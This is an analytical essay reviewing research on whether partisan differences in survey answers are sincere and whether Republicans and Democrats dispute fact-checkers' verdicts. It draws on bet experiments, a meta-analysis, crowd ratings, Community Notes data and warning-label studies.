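In January 2017, after Trump claimed that his inauguration had drawn a bigger crowd than Barack Obama's, Schaffner and Luks showed people photographs of the two crowds and asked which had more people in it. About 15% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats picked Trump's crowd, which was plainly smaller. Anyone can see the answer, so deliberate misreporting is the natural explanation for the difference. If the Democrats' 4% is a fair measure of carelessness, about 11% of Republicans were cheerleading and the great majority were not.

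Official records can serve the same purpose as a photograph. After Republican politicians attacked postal voting in 2020, Shino, Smith and Uribe asked registered voters in Florida how they usually voted. A sizeable share of the Republicans whose state records showed they usually voted by mail said they usually voted in person.

Few political claims are as easy to check as these, but bets on future events work for a wider range, because the researcher and the respondent only have to agree afterwards on what happened. Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump’s Big Lie*, used bets to study the belief that Joe Biden won the 2020 election only through fraud. In late November 2020, when Trump's allies were predicting that evidence of fraud would keep him in office, they asked 932 Republicans who would be president on 21 January. Each then chose a ticket for a $100 drawing, which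 could win only if the man named on it was president that day. Trump was predicted by 26.6%, but only 20.9% bet on him, so about four-fifths of those who predicted a Trump victory seem to have meant it. The following July, amid rumours that Trump would return to office by the end of August, 14.9% of Republicans said that he would. In a separate group choosing tickets for a $500 drawing, 14.5% bet on it.

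With about a thousand entrants, a chance to win $100 was worth only about ten cents. But ten cents an answer had been enough to shrink the partisan gap in Bullock and colleagues' second experiment, so the small effect here is still informative.

Someone could believe that fraud decided the election but bet against Trump's return because they doubted that any court would act on it, so Graham and Yair also tested the belief in other ways. When asked directly, 55.0% of Republicans agreed that Biden had won only because of fraud. Other respondents saw that statement in a list and reported only how many of the statements they agreed with, which hid their opinion of each one. By comparing their totals with those of people whose list lacked the statement, Graham and Yair estimated agreement at 52.7%, which differed from the direct result by well within the margin of error. Republicans' answers also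 didn't change detectably when they were asked to be honest, or when they could first say that electing Biden was the wrong decision, in case they had been using the fraud question to express that view.

About half of the Republicans who endorsed the claim said "definitely", and the rest said "probably". Those who said "definitely" held steady in a second survey, averaging 0.91 on a scale where 1 meant "definitely due to voter fraud". By comparison, Republicans who had been certain of an earlier Trump claim, that millions of people voted illegally in 2016, averaged only 0.64 the second time. The samples came from Mechanical Turk, so 55% is not a national estimate, but these results are hard to read as anything other than a real factual dispute.

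Graham used bets again after the 2024 election, when the parties swapped opinions of the economy within a few months. Observers had often taken such convenient swaps as a sign of insincerity. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Graham asked more than 2,800 adults in April and May 2025 to predict unpublished growth, unemployment and inflation figures. A randomly chosen group could earn $2 for a correct prediction. Republicans were 0.44 standard deviations more positive than Democrats without the bonus and 0.38 with it. That drop is small enough to be chance. If the answers in each party follow a bell curve of the same width, a gap of 0.44 means that a random Republican is more optimistic than a random Democrat about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the parties did not differ.

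The bonus made people try harder. They took longer and looked more things up, but the reasons they wrote down hardly changed, and neither did the gap between Republicans and Democrats. Many people seem to sincerely change their view of the economy when the presidency changes hands. But they were making forecasts, so they could disagree about the next quarter's growth without disagreeing about any fact that a fact-checker could have looked up.

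### Forty-four studies on one scale

Studies of the crowd photographs and the stolen-election claim reach different conclusions, and one could support almost any view by picking the right study. Graham has since combined the original data from 44 American studies in a meta-analysis. The studies came from 25 articles and preprints and included about 250,000 answers from 71,000 people. He scored every answer from 0 (most Democratic) to 1 (most Republican). Most of the studies compared ordinary survey answers with answers from people who had been given a treatment meant to reduce expressive responding, such as payment or a request for honesty.

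Without treatment, the average gap between the parties was about 19% of the scale. A yes-or-no question would show the same gap if, for example, 60% of Republicans and 41% of Democrats gave the answer that suits Republicans. Out of 100 people from each party, 81 Republicans could then be paired with a Democrat who gave the same answer.

Treatment reduced the partisan gap by about 5 points, or roughly a quarter, to 14%. The rest remained even when people had a reason to be accurate, which suggests that the gap is mostly sincere. Paying people for correct answers reduced the gap by about a third, much less than the 55–60% that Bullock and colleagues had found. Asking people to be honest reduced it by only about 2 points, and hiding their answers in a list made no detectable difference.

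Graham also compared the average Democrat's answer with the average Republican's on each of 242 questions. The correlation between them was 0.81 without treatment and 0.86 with it, so on questions where Democrats' answers average higher, Republicans' usually do too. A high correlation doesn't mean that the parties agree, because it would be a perfect 1 if Republicans averaged exactly 19 points higher than Democrats on every question. But together, the correlation and the size of the gap suggest that the parties have a good deal in common. Graham concludes that expressive responding is a modest part of partisan bias, and that partisan bias is a modest part of what people believe.

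The 14% may overstate sincere disagreement. Some treatments were probably too weak to stop all the cheerleading, and people who don't know the answer have no reason to stop guessing in their party's favour. Payment may also make people think more even-handedly before they answer, so lying may not explain all of the 5-point drop.

Under both accounts, expressive responding should be more common among strong partisans, who care more about helping their side, and the well educated, who know better which answer helps it. Graham found no good evidence of either pattern. The untreated gap was widest among the less educated, the reverse of what Marietta and Barker reported. Different topics may explain the disagreement. Marietta and Barker asked about large controversies on which graduates are likely to know their own side's position, whereas many of the 44 studies asked about statistics and news.

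### People who don't know

Some of the people behind the remaining gap may have no belief about the matter. In mid-2017, Shen and colleagues asked about nine contested claims, including whether Obama was born in the United States. When the questions had no "don't know" option, as is typical of commercial polls, people were 35 points more likely to choose the right answer if it suited their party. The gap fell to 21 points when the researchers added a "don't know" option and told people that it was fine not to know. It was 22 points with the best multiple-choice wording, and about 10 when people rated the claims and the researchers counted an answer as correct only if the person was completely certain of it. The published version, *A Measurement Gap?* (2025), attributes much of the gap in commercial polls to "motivated guessing by the ignorant" rather than to cheerleading.

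The strictest scoring probably makes the parties look closer than they are. If few people in either party are certain of the right answer, the gap between the parties has to be small. This scoring also treats a Republican who is sure that Obama was born abroad the same as one who has no idea, though the first is the one with whom a fact-checker has a factual dispute. The lower figure of 10 points measures knowledge and gives little indication of how many people are confidently wrong. The effect of the "don't know" option is harder to dismiss.

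### Does it matter whether they mean it?

In *Expressive Survey Responding*, Malka and Adelman (2022) doubt that insincerity explains much of the partisan difference in stated beliefs. They call the evidence for it on divisive political matters "limited and ambiguous". They also argue that when an experiment does change people's answers, it is often because the reported beliefs were interchangeable justifications for a loyalty that stays the same. If so, a fact-checker achieves little by refuting one of these beliefs, because the loyal partisan can switch to another.

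One result from Bullock and colleagues can support either side of this argument. In their 2008 experiment, people who gave more Democratic answers to the factual questions were more likely to intend to vote for Obama. Among unpaid respondents, a one-standard-deviation difference in answers went with a difference of 22 percentage points in the chance of supporting him, compared with 13 points among those who could win a prize. Bullock and colleagues concluded that ordinary surveys exaggerate how closely factual beliefs are related to votes. If Malka and Adelman are right, however, the unpaid answers may be the better guide to politics, because people vote out of the same loyalty that they express to pollsters.

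Graham replies that someone who does not believe a claim shouldn't count as a believer just because he acts like one. This seems right for disputes about fact-checkers. Better evidence might persuade a voter who thinks a verdict is false, but a voter who privately accepts the verdict doesn't need persuading, even if the two vote the same way.

### What the choice of questions does to an average

Any average gap between the parties depends on which questions researchers ask. Suppose the parties differ by 40 points on ten questions and by 2 points on ninety others. The average gap is 40 points over the ten questions and 5.8 points over all hundred. Both figures are correct, and a researcher could report either as the distance between the parties.

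People who study expressive responding choose questions on which they expect partisan answers, so Graham's 19% is probably larger than the gap on political facts in general. In *A Gap in Our Understanding?*, Roush and Sood (2022) collected 187 knowledge questions from 47 surveys and found an average gap between the parties of only about six and a half points. On roughly 30% of the questions, the gap ran opposite to the direction they expected. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because Roush and Sood measured knowledge of the right answer while Graham measured distance along a scale. Pollsters also chose Roush and Sood's questions for their own purposes, and nobody has a complete list of political facts from which to draw a fair sample.

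A low average gap can also mislead. A survey with one question about whether the election was stolen and fifty about less contentious matters would show a small average gap, even though that one belief may matter more than the other fifty combined. Fact-checkers also don't choose claims at random, and the parties may well differ more over the claims fact-checkers choose than over the typical survey question. The most relevant gap for fact-checking is therefore the one on claims that fact-checkers have rated, measured before people hear the verdict.

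## Do partisans reach the fact-checkers' verdicts when no fact-checker is named?

Blind ratings, which people give without hearing a fact-checker's verdict, are the most direct test of whether partisans dispute the facts or the fact-checker. Suppose PolitiFact has rated a post about libraries false, and a Republican who distrusts PolitiFact rates the post without knowing that. If he also says it is false, his complaint can't be that PolitiFact got this fact wrong. If he says it is true, he disputes the fact, though he may have other complaints about PolitiFact too.

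The test is imperfect because some raters will remember a fact-check they once read, and others may answer out of loyalty to their side. Researchers have also sorted raters by party much more often than by trust in fact-checkers. Party is only a rough substitute for trust, since many Democrats think fact-checkers are biased and many Republicans don't.

### Crowds and professionals on the same articles

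Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, compared how ordinary Americans and professional fact-checkers judged articles from a set of 796 that Facebook supplied. Facebook's software had looked for articles that dealt with civic or health topics, seemed likely to be false or misleading, or were spreading widely. The researchers dropped dead links and articles whose headline and opening sentence made no factual claim, then drew 207 at random from the rest. They could not check how Facebook had selected the articles, but the sample was probably closer to a fact-checker's usual workload than headlines that researchers pick themselves.

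Three freelance fact-checkers read each article in full and spent up to half an hour researching it. In February 2020, 1,128 people from Mechanical Turk rated 20 articles each. They saw only the headline and opening sentence, plus the publisher's name in half the cases, and took about 36 seconds per article. Nobody told them the fact-checkers' verdicts. The researchers chose not to pay them for agreeing with the fact-checkers, since critics could then have accused the crowd of sharing the fact-checkers' bias.

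Everyone answered seven questions about each article on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the answers. They then simulated crowds of different sizes, each with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and calculated the correlation between a crowd's ratings and the fact-checkers' average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

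Ratings from a crowd of eight who knew the publisher correlated with the fact-checkers' ratings at 0.58, and a crowd of twelve who didn't know it reached 0.57. Neither was significantly lower than the fact-checkers' average correlation with one another, which was 0.62. A crowd of 22 who knew the publisher reached 0.66, which was significantly higher.

That last comparison flatters the crowd. It sets the crowd against the average of three fact-checkers, whose individual quirks partly cancel out, but sets the fact-checkers against each other one at a time. If three fact-checkers correlate with one another at 0.62 and their ratings are equally spread out, a fourth who was just as good should correlate with their average at

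3 × 0.62 / √(3 + 6 × 0.62) ≈ 0.72.

By this standard, 22 laypeople did a little worse than one additional professional. This is still striking, because the laypeople had read only two sentences and looked nothing up.

The crowd was also good at telling true articles from the rest. When most of the fact-checkers called one article true but not another, a crowd of 26 people who knew each article's publisher rated the first higher 86% of the time. Individual members did much worse, and often misjudged headlines that the crowd got right.

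### Republicans on their own

A balanced crowd suits a platform that wants cheap ratings, but its average rating can hide what each party thinks. Suppose a false story flatters Republicans, who rate it 5 out of 7, while Democrats rate it 1. The average is 3, below the midpoint of 4, so the crowd agrees with the fact-checkers that the story is false, even though its Republican members believe it. Allen and colleagues count this cancelling of biases as an advantage, and for their purpose it is, but the crowd's average doesn't show whether Republicans share the fact-checkers' view.

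Allen and colleagues also simulated crowds of 26 people from a single party. Crowds of Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers significantly more than crowds of Republicans did. The difference appeared even on nonpolitical articles, so loyalty to a party's account of events can't fully explain it. Republicans may have trusted the news less in general, or the Republicans who worked on Mechanical Turk may not have been typical of their party. Allen and colleagues warn that their sample was not nationally representative.

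The seven questions also complicate the comparison, because some asked whether the article was true or accurate and others asked whether it was objective and free of bias. By the usual formula, answers to any two of the seven correlated at about 0.77, so raters apparently made little distinction between an untrue article and an unfair one. If people judge fact-checkers in the same way, the complaints "they are wrong" and "they are biased" may be harder to separate in practice than in theory.

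Ratings of whole news sites show more common ground. Mosleh (2024), in *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, describes a study with four colleagues in which eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 sites, of which 20 were mainstream, 20 hyper-partisan and 20 fake news. A politically balanced panel of laypeople (970, according to Reason magazine) also rated the sites. The researchers applied both sets of ratings to links people had shared on Twitter before the 2020 election. Users of pro-Trump hashtags had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites as users of pro-Biden hashtags, whichever set of ratings was used.

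MIT Sloan's *Online content moderation* adds that Trump's supporters still shared more low-quality links when quality was measured only by Republican laypeople's ratings. So Republicans must on the whole have given lower ratings to the sites that Trump's online supporters favoured, without any fact-checker to prompt them.

This is good evidence against the idea that only liberal journalists look down on those sites, but weaker evidence about whether partisans agree on particular facts. Allen and colleagues point out that people overwhelmingly distrust publishers they have never heard of. A Republican who rates an obscure site poorly may never have read it, and might believe one of its stories if a friend posted it.

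### Stories that suit one side

Partisans agree least with fact-checkers about false stories that favour their own side. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) reports an experiment in which some participants rated the accuracy of news stories with no fact-checker shown. Conservatives gave fake stories that favoured liberals an average of 2.45, well below the midpoint of 4, but gave fake stories that favoured conservatives 4.71. Liberals gave fake stories that favoured liberals 3.77, slightly below the midpoint.

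So conservatives agreed with a fact-checker about the stories that hurt them but, on average, disagreed about the stories that helped them. That disagreement is a factual dispute, and replacing the fact-checker with someone they like better would not by itself end it. However, the average rating of 4.71 is only slightly on the believing side of the scale, and could mean that many people were unsure.

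Stanford University's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth* describes an experiment in which researchers invented fake headlines, some of them outlandish, such as one in which Trump beat a chess grandmaster. Both his supporters and his opponents gave more credence to fake headlines that suited their views than to true ones that didn't. The researchers told participants that the study was about memory and communication, whereas earlier experiments had told people what they were testing. People who know that their judgment is being tested may be more careful than they are while scrolling, so the earlier experiments could make them look more even-handed than they are. However, participants in the Stanford study may have doubted both kinds of headline and doubted the unwelcome ones more.

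Northeastern University reports that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say they believed false headlines, but that participants of all kinds who got a headline wrong had an inkling that they were wrong. If that holds for political headlines in particular, some apparent factual disputes are closer to hopeful guesses, like those that account for part of the partisan gap in polls.

According to the University of Michigan's *Reviewing evidence improves crowdworkers’ misinformation judgments, reduces partisan bias* (2023), laypeople who searched the internet for evidence before rating an article made better and less partisan judgments. A large panel of them, each judging independently, would do better than a small panel of journalists. The drop in partisanship suggests that much of the partisan difference in quick ratings comes from people having little besides their politics to go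 on.

Searching does not remove the effect of a person's background, though. For *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on crowdsourced fact-checking, American crowd workers used a search engine to judge politicians' statements that PolitiFact or an Australian fact-checker had already rated. This sample is close to ideal for the present question because fact-checkers chose the statements. The thesis reports that the workers tried to find reliable sources, but that their backgrounds affected how objectively they judged, and that they agreed poorly with one another whether the scale had three, six or a hundred levels. When the researcher merged neighbouring ratings, the crowd's judgments did separate true statements from false ones.

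A high correlation can hide a bitter dispute about a few items, just as a small average gap can. Suppose the fact-checkers rate half of 100 headlines true and half false, and Republicans disagree about only six, calling three of the true ones false and three of the false ones true. Even if those six are the most political headlines in the set, the correlation between Republicans' answers and the fact-checkers' is 0.88, far above the 0.62 among the three professionals.

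### When people choose what to judge

In the experiments so far, researchers decided which items people rated. Birdwatch, the pilot version of X's Community Notes, let its users choose, and the results look much more partisan. Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied it in 2022. According to Martel's (2024) summary, they found that users were more likely to flag posts from the other party, and to think well of a fact-check when its writer shared their politics.

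The first of these findings is compatible with accurate judgment, since someone who examines only one party's posts can still be right about all of them. Martel suggests that partisans who can choose what to report may pick posts because they come from the other side, whereas someone who has to rate a random article can't choose it that way.

The finding about fact-checks is harder to explain away, because it concerns how users judged existing notes. Users still chose which notes to rate, and they rated quality rather than truth. But at least some of the difference very likely came from partisans accepting weak arguments from their own side and rejecting good ones from the other side.

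Community Notes now tries to filter this out by requiring agreement between people who usually disagree. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 notes users had proposed on English-language posts between January 2023 and June 2024. They estimated each poster's party mostly from the accounts the poster followed. About 60% of the proposed notes were on posts by Republicans, as were almost 70% of the 19,569 notes that passed the filter.

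| | On Republicans' posts | On Democrats' posts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% | 1.5 |
| Notes rated helpful | 69.79% | 30.21% | 2.3 |

The filter widened the gap, passing 10.4% of the notes proposed on Republicans' posts and 6.8% of those on Democrats' posts. It should have narrowed the gap if Democrats had simply been flagging Republicans out of spite. The filter does screen out spiteful notes, and only 13 of the 1,011 notes that users proposed on Joe Biden's posts passed. Renault and colleagues also found that Democrats post more on X than Republicans do, so the gap isn't a result of Republicans posting more. The ratio depends somewhat on how one guesses people's politics, and falls to 1.7 with one of their methods alone.

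These results undercut the argument that fact-checkers must be biased if they rule against Republicans more often, because a system in which conservatives can block a note also flagged Republicans more often. However, the raters often know what a professional fact-checker said, because many notes cite fact-checks. Renault and colleagues also did not compare individual posts with fact-checkers' ratings, so the raters and the fact-checkers could both find more errors among Republicans while identifying different errors.

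The filter removes disagreement before anyone can count it. About 91% of the proposed notes never passed, and some of those must have been accurate notes on which the two camps split. MIT Sloan cites a study in which notes about COVID-19 vaccines agreed with expert judgment about 97.5% of the time, but the notes that partisans block are probably the ones on which Republicans and fact-checkers differ most.

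### Do the professionals agree with one another?

Fact-checkers, whose verdict has served as the standard so far, don't always agree. The three professionals Allen and colleagues hired could call each article true, misleading or false, or say they weren't sure. All three gave the same answer for 49.3% of the articles, two agreed on 42.0%, and each gave a different answer on 8.7%. Their finer ratings agreed less on political articles (a correlation of 0.56) than on other articles (0.69). The researchers discussed early disagreements with the fact-checkers and found reasoned differences and no sign of sloppiness.

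Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, criticize the method itself. They object that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as though it contained one, and rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events have happened. They argue that fact-checkers do both on the assumption that facts are unambiguous and leave no room for real political debate. A fact-checker who assumes this will see a politician who interprets the facts differently as lying to some degree.

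In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, Amazeen (2015) replied that Uscinski and Butler had generalised from examples taken from outlets that did not fact-check regularly or consistently, without measuring how common the problems were. Amazeen also presented a study in which fact-checkers agreed closely. Allen and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.66 from another of Amazeen's studies, which compared PolitiFact with FactCheck.org.

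Later researchers got very different numbers from one another.

| Study | Fact-checkers | What they checked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check* | PolitiFact and The Washington Post's Fact Checker | Statements by 2016 presidential candidates | As low as 0.47, according to Allen and colleagues |
| Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking” fact checkers* | PolitiFact and Snopes | All matching claims, 2016–2022 | 69.6% identical ratings, one outright contradiction in 749 |

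An earlier draft of Lim's study, whose abstract Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2017) reproduces, gave the agreement as a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. Kappa discounts the agreement that two judges would reach by luck. If they agree on a share *pₒ* of claims and chance alone would produce *pₑ*, then

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*).

Kappa adjusts agreement for chance, so two fact-checkers who agree 70% of the time when chance alone would give 40% have a kappa of 0.5. Lee and colleagues report a raw percentage without this adjustment, which matters a good deal in their data because fact-checkers mostly examine dubious claims. Only 11% of PolitiFact's ratings and 29% of Snopes's were "True" or "Mostly True". If both had rated claims at random in those proportions, they would have agreed about two-thirds of the time on whether a claim was at least "Mostly True".

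The two studies also compared different material. Lim looked at statements by candidates, who choose their words carefully, and found good agreement on obvious truths and outright falsehoods but much less in the range of "Half True" and "Mostly False". Snopes specialises in rumours, which are more often plainly right or wrong. One of the matching claims was that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before a heart attack.

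The near-perfect result of Lee and colleagues also depends on which differences one excuses. Of their 749 matching claims, 228 had different ratings. They attributed 98 of these differences to Snopes's extra categories, such as "Miscaptioned", 57 to claims that were not quite the same, 59 to a difference in focus and 13 to timing. For example, both fact-checkers found that members of Congress had not received a 21% pay rise, but PolitiFact chose "Mostly False" over "False" because members' office budgets had gone up.

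Setting aside pairs that weren't the same claim, and perhaps those where the scales differed, is reasonable. That leaves 594 claims, 88% of which received identical ratings. A politician rated "False" instead of "Mostly False" might not dismiss the remaining disagreements so easily. Even 88% may be too high, because the researchers inspected only the pairs whose ratings disagreed, and some pairs with identical ratings may also have been about different claims.

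The single contradiction is the kind of problem Uscinski and Butler complained about. Ben Carson, a former Republican presidential candidate, had written that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose his citizenship. Posts claimed that he wanted this for illegal immigrants. Snopes and PolitiFact disagreed about what his words meant. Snopes assumed that "anyone" meant immigrants and rated the claim "Mostly True", while PolitiFact thought the word could include any American and rated the claim "Mostly False".

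Fact-checkers also seldom check the same claims. Lim found that both organisations had checked only one statement in ten, and Lee and colleagues found that matching claims made up about 6.5% of each fact-checker's output. The overlap depends on the subject, however. *Cross-Checking Journalistic Fact-Checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found that The Washington Post had checked 77.4% of the false and misleading statements by Trump that PolitiFact had checked.

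It makes sense to ask whether Republicans reach the fact-checkers' verdict on claims that are plainly true or false. Towards the middle of the scale, fact-checkers often disagree with each other, so a voter who rejects PolitiFact's "Half True" may be agreeing with another fact-checker. Poynter (2017), the journalism institute that now owns PolitiFact, acknowledged while discussing Lim's draft that assigning a rating is an editorial method and not a scientific one. The laypeople in *In Crowd Veritas* could also separate true from false but could not agree on finer grades.

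Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered Amazeen that fact-checkers might agree because they share political biases and not because they have found the truth. This is logically right, since even perfect agreement could come from a shared bias.

Blind ratings can test the suspicion because they include people who don't share the supposed bias. Republicans agreed with the fact-checkers less than Democrats did, as Uscinski would expect. But Allen and colleagues also found that, in both parties, people who knew more about politics agreed with the fact-checkers more, as did people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking. If the verdicts were mostly liberal opinion, well-informed Republicans should have been the quickest to notice and disagree. They may have absorbed some of the same reporting that the fact-checkers relied on, but shared bias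 alone doesn't explain the pattern well. Uscinski's objection is stronger for predictions and for claims about what caused an economic or social change, where the fact-checkers and the Republicans who agree with them may all be guessing.

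## Does a verdict persuade people who distrust the one who gives it?

Blind ratings record what people think before they hear a verdict, and showing them the verdict reveals how much weight they give it. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, tested warning labels in 21 experiments with 14,133 people in the United States. The labels reduced belief in false headlines even among people who distrusted fact-checkers. If these people had rejected fact-checkers completely, they would have rated a false headline the same with or without a "False" label, or might even have believed it more out of defiance, which researchers call a backfire effect.

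### What labels do to people who distrust them

Martel and Rand first measured distrust by asking 1,000 social media users eight questions. One question, given in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024), was how often people could trust professional fact-checkers "to check the news fairly". As with Pew's question, a low score does not show whether a person also thinks the verdicts are wrong. But the scores helped to predict who would choose to see warning labels in a later task.

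Republicans trusted fact-checkers less than Democrats did, whether the fact-checkers leaned left or right, according to MIT Sloan's press release *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024). Republicans who knew more about how news is produced, or did better on a reasoning test, trusted fact-checkers even less. Yet in the blind ratings that Allen and colleagues collected, better-informed and more reflective people of both parties agreed with fact-checkers more. If both results hold for the same Republicans, those who distrust fact-checkers most are also the most likely to reach the same verdicts on their own. This is only suggestive, because the two studies used different people and different tests of knowledge, but if it is true, disagreement about facts alone would not easily explain the distrust.

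In the experiments, participants saw between 12 and 36 true and false headlines, balanced between the parties. Martel and Rand randomly assigned them to see either no labels or labels like Facebook's on most of the false headlines. In ten experiments, participants rated how accurate each headline was, and in eleven they rated how willing they were to share it. Sixteen of the 21 experiments ran on eight recruitment platforms, so the results do not depend on one pool of online workers.

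| Reduction caused by labels | All participants | Those who trusted fact-checkers least |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in false headlines | 27.6% | 12.9% |
| Sharing of false headlines | 24.7% | 16.7% |

These percentages are relative to the group without labels. If 40 people in 100 would believe a headline without a label, a 27.6% reduction leaves about 29 believers and a 12.9% reduction leaves about 35. Among strongly distrustful participants, labels had about half their average effect on belief and two-thirds of their average effect on sharing. The contrast with the most trusting participants must be larger, because the average includes the distrustful. Some of the difference may come from using relative percentages. If distrustful people believed more false headlines to begin with, the same drop in points would be a smaller percentage for them, as five points is 25% of 20 but only 12.5% of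 40.

The result for sharing is less settled than the result for belief. Martel's 2023 thesis, *Are Fact-checks Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-checkers?*, reported an earlier analysis of 21 experiments with 15,983 participants. That analysis found that trust changed the labels' effect on belief, but no evidence that it changed their effect on sharing. In both analyses, labels reduced belief and sharing even among the most distrustful participants.

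Stated distrust weakens a verdict's effect without cancelling it. This can be reasonable, because a person who thinks fact-checkers are right only a little more often than chance still learns something from a label. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy also mentions that people may trust fact-checkers' skill while distrusting their choice of headlines to check.

### When the fact-checker is openly on the other side

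Martel and Rand sorted people by the distrust they already had. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* instead describes an attempt to vary the fact-checker's politics while keeping the verdict the same. The researchers recruited 110 liberals and 106 conservatives online in April 2024. Everyone rated six real and six fake headlines on a scale from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate).

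One group saw no fact-checker and gave the blind ratings in which conservatives tended to believe fake stories that favoured their own side. A second group first read about a "Blue Fact-Checker" that leaned liberal and often rated conservative politicians' statements false. A third read about a "Red Fact-Checker" with the opposite leaning and record. Participants in the second and third groups had to show they understood which side their fact-checker favoured. They then saw a warning and a short correction with each fake headline, worded identically for Blue and Red. The researchers had chosen only fake headlines that both left-leaning fact-checkers and right-leaning or centrist ones had debunked, so either Blue or Red could plausibly have written the correction.

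| Average rating of fake headlines that favoured | No fact-checker | Fact-checker from the reader's side | Fact-checker from the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader's own side | 4.24 | 2.64 | 2.81 |
| The other side | 2.38 | 2.05 | 1.81 |

For stories that people wanted to believe, an opposing fact-checker worked about as well as a friendly one. In the hardest case, conservatives read a pro-conservative story that the Blue Fact-Checker called false. They rated it 3.19 on average, compared with 4.71 when there was no fact-checker, a shift from the believing side of the midpoint to the doubting side. The Red Fact-Checker brought the rating down to 2.87, but with 38 conservatives in one group and 30 in the other, the experiment was too small to show whether Red did better.

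When a story favoured the other side, only the fact-checker from that side lowered ratings by more than chance would explain. The researchers suggest that people are more convinced when a fact-checker rules against its own side, as Blue does when it debunks a liberal story. In separate analyses, the effect was reliable for conservatives but not for liberals, and the researchers advise caution because the sample was small.

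The experiment shows that people can know a fact-checker is biased and still accept its verdict. It is weaker evidence about people who have resented PolitiFact for years, because participants had no history with the Blue Fact-Checker. They also read a correction along with the warning, and the reasons in it may have persuaded them regardless of who gave them.

### Believing the correction and keeping the candidate

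At the Republican convention in 2016, Donald Trump spoke of rising crime, although FBI figures showed a long decline. When a reporter raised this, Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, questioned the figures and suggested that nobody could trust the FBI after it declined to recommend charges against Hillary Clinton. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2019) based an experiment on this exchange in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*. On 30 September 2016, they surveyed 1,203 people through the polling firm Morning Consult and 2,983 on Mechanical Turk.

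Some participants read an article about birdwatching. The others read a news article about Trump's claims, in one of four versions: the claims alone, the claims with a fact-check citing the FBI figures, both of these with Manafort's denial, or all three with his attack on the FBI. Everyone then said how crime had changed, on a five-point scale where higher numbers meant a larger increase.

In the Morning Consult sample, Trump's supporters averaged 4.17 after reading only his claims and 3.31 after also reading the fact-check. The fact-check had a similar effect in the Mechanical Turk sample. Trump's supporters still thought crime had risen more than Clinton's supporters thought it had, but reading the fact-check without Manafort's reply changed both groups' views by about the same amount.

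At the same time, Trump's supporters thought worse of the source. Those who read the fact-check rated the article as less fair than did those who read only the claims. In the Morning Consult sample, supporters' average rating of the accuracy of federal crime statistics fell from 3.0 to 2.7 on a four-point scale. Supporters seem to have accepted a fact while rejecting its source, but both results are averages, so they do not show how many people did both.

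Fact-checkers may therefore lose goodwill even when their corrections work. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* (2023) describes two experiments in Chile, with 1,472 participants, in which political fact-checks made beliefs more accurate but reduced trust in the media. Marietta and Barker had seen a similar reaction among Clinton's detractors in California. These results give some support to Zuckerberg's complaint that fact-checkers destroyed trust. But if people resent accurate corrections of their own candidate, a fact-checker can avoid that resentment only by leaving the candidate's errors uncorrected.

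The fact-check had no measurable effect on how favourably Trump's supporters viewed him. Nyhan and colleagues found the same in a second experiment, on the night of the first presidential debate. Participants saw Trump's claim that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio, and half of them also read that unemployment had fallen in both states. Among Trump's supporters, the correction lowered the average answer about unemployment by 0.54 on a five-point scale. Five days later, those who had read it were somewhat less likely to think he had won the debate, but no less likely to intend to vote for him.

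Accepting a fact is different from accepting its political meaning, so researchers have to measure both. A researcher who had measured only opinions of Trump would have concluded that his supporters rejected the fact-checks, while one who had measured only beliefs about crime might have expected him to lose votes. Supporters can believe that crime has fallen and still think there is too much of it, or care more about judges and taxes. They may also have assumed all along that Trump exaggerates, so one more exaggeration gives them no new reason to change their vote. A supporter who says that a fact-check "proves nothing" may agree with every number in it but object to what he thinks it implies about Trump.

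Nyhan and colleagues also found no evidence that Trump supporters who accepted the decline in crime explained it in a way that suited their politics, such as by crediting tougher policing. But they tested only claims by Trump, so the experiments cannot show whether Clinton's supporters would have responded the same way to a correction of her.

### Could something other than the verdict explain this?

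People might respond to a label without being persuaded by the fact-checker, for example because the label makes them more cautious. If labels made readers suspicious in general, readers should also have given lower ratings to the real headlines, which had no labels. In the experiment with Blue and Red, they didn't. Real headlines that suited the reader's politics averaged 5.39 without a fact-checker, 5.22 with a friendly one and 5.36 with an opposing one.

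But a label might work only by prompting people to look again at that particular headline and notice for themselves that it sounds absurd. Researchers could test this by putting "False" labels on some true headlines, where a second look should turn up fewer faults, and telling participants afterwards. The corrections of Trump are harder to explain this way, because rereading his speech would not reveal that the homicide rate had halved since 1991. However, those corrections cited official statistics, so they are better evidence that people accept unwelcome data than that they accept a verdict alone.

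Fear for one's reputation could reduce sharing, since friends may think less of someone who posts a story marked false. This fits one of Martel and Rand's results. Labels reduced belief slightly more than sharing among all participants, but among the most distrustful they reduced sharing by 16.7% and belief by 12.9%. Some distrustful people may believe a labelled story but not share it. The comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different experiments with different questions. Reputation explains the accuracy ratings less well, because people gave them in an online survey with no friends watching.

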